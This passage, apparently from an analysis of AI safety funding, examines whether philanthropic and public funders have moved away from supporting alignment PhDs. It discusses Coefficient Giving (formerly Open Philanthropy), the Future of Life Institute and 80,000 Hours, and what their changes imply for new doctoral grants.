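The public explanation from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, doesn't rely on short timelines. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says only that transformative progress is possible in "the coming decades". The funder's call used the same words in March 2026, when UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) passed it on to the university's science staff. Grantmakers may privately expect transformative AI much sooner, but the cautious wording of a call for proposals is poor evidence either way.

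Philanthropists may also be funding alignment PhDs outside the two named PhD programmes. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical safety team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. Some grants for technical research go to professors, who may use them to pay PhD students, and those students wouldn't appear in the table of classes above.

### Who has moved away from PhDs

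Open Philanthropy has moved furthest from dedicated doctoral grants, but it still funds individual PhD students under its new name. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral grants and may resume them. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran a competition for doctoral grants as recently as last November. Public funders have cut PhD places, but the cuts did not target AI.

80,000 Hours is the only one of these organisations that has publicly linked a change of direction to shorter timelines, but it left its old advice on PhDs in place. The two funders that cut back most gave no reason or a very general one. They may have decided that five years was too long to wait, but they may also have had less money or expected universities to pay anyway. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence about whether PhDs are still worth funding, and not a good reason for another funder to make the same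 cuts.

In 2022, a student could apply to two dedicated programmes that offered up to five years of support. Neither is open to a student applying this autumn, who will probably have to combine university funding with a smaller or more general grant. If good applicants are now failing to find money for alignment PhDs, a new doctoral grant would have a larger counterfactual effect than the old ones did. Coefficient Giving could help settle whether this is happening by publishing how many PhD applicants it turns down for lack of funds, and what they do instead.
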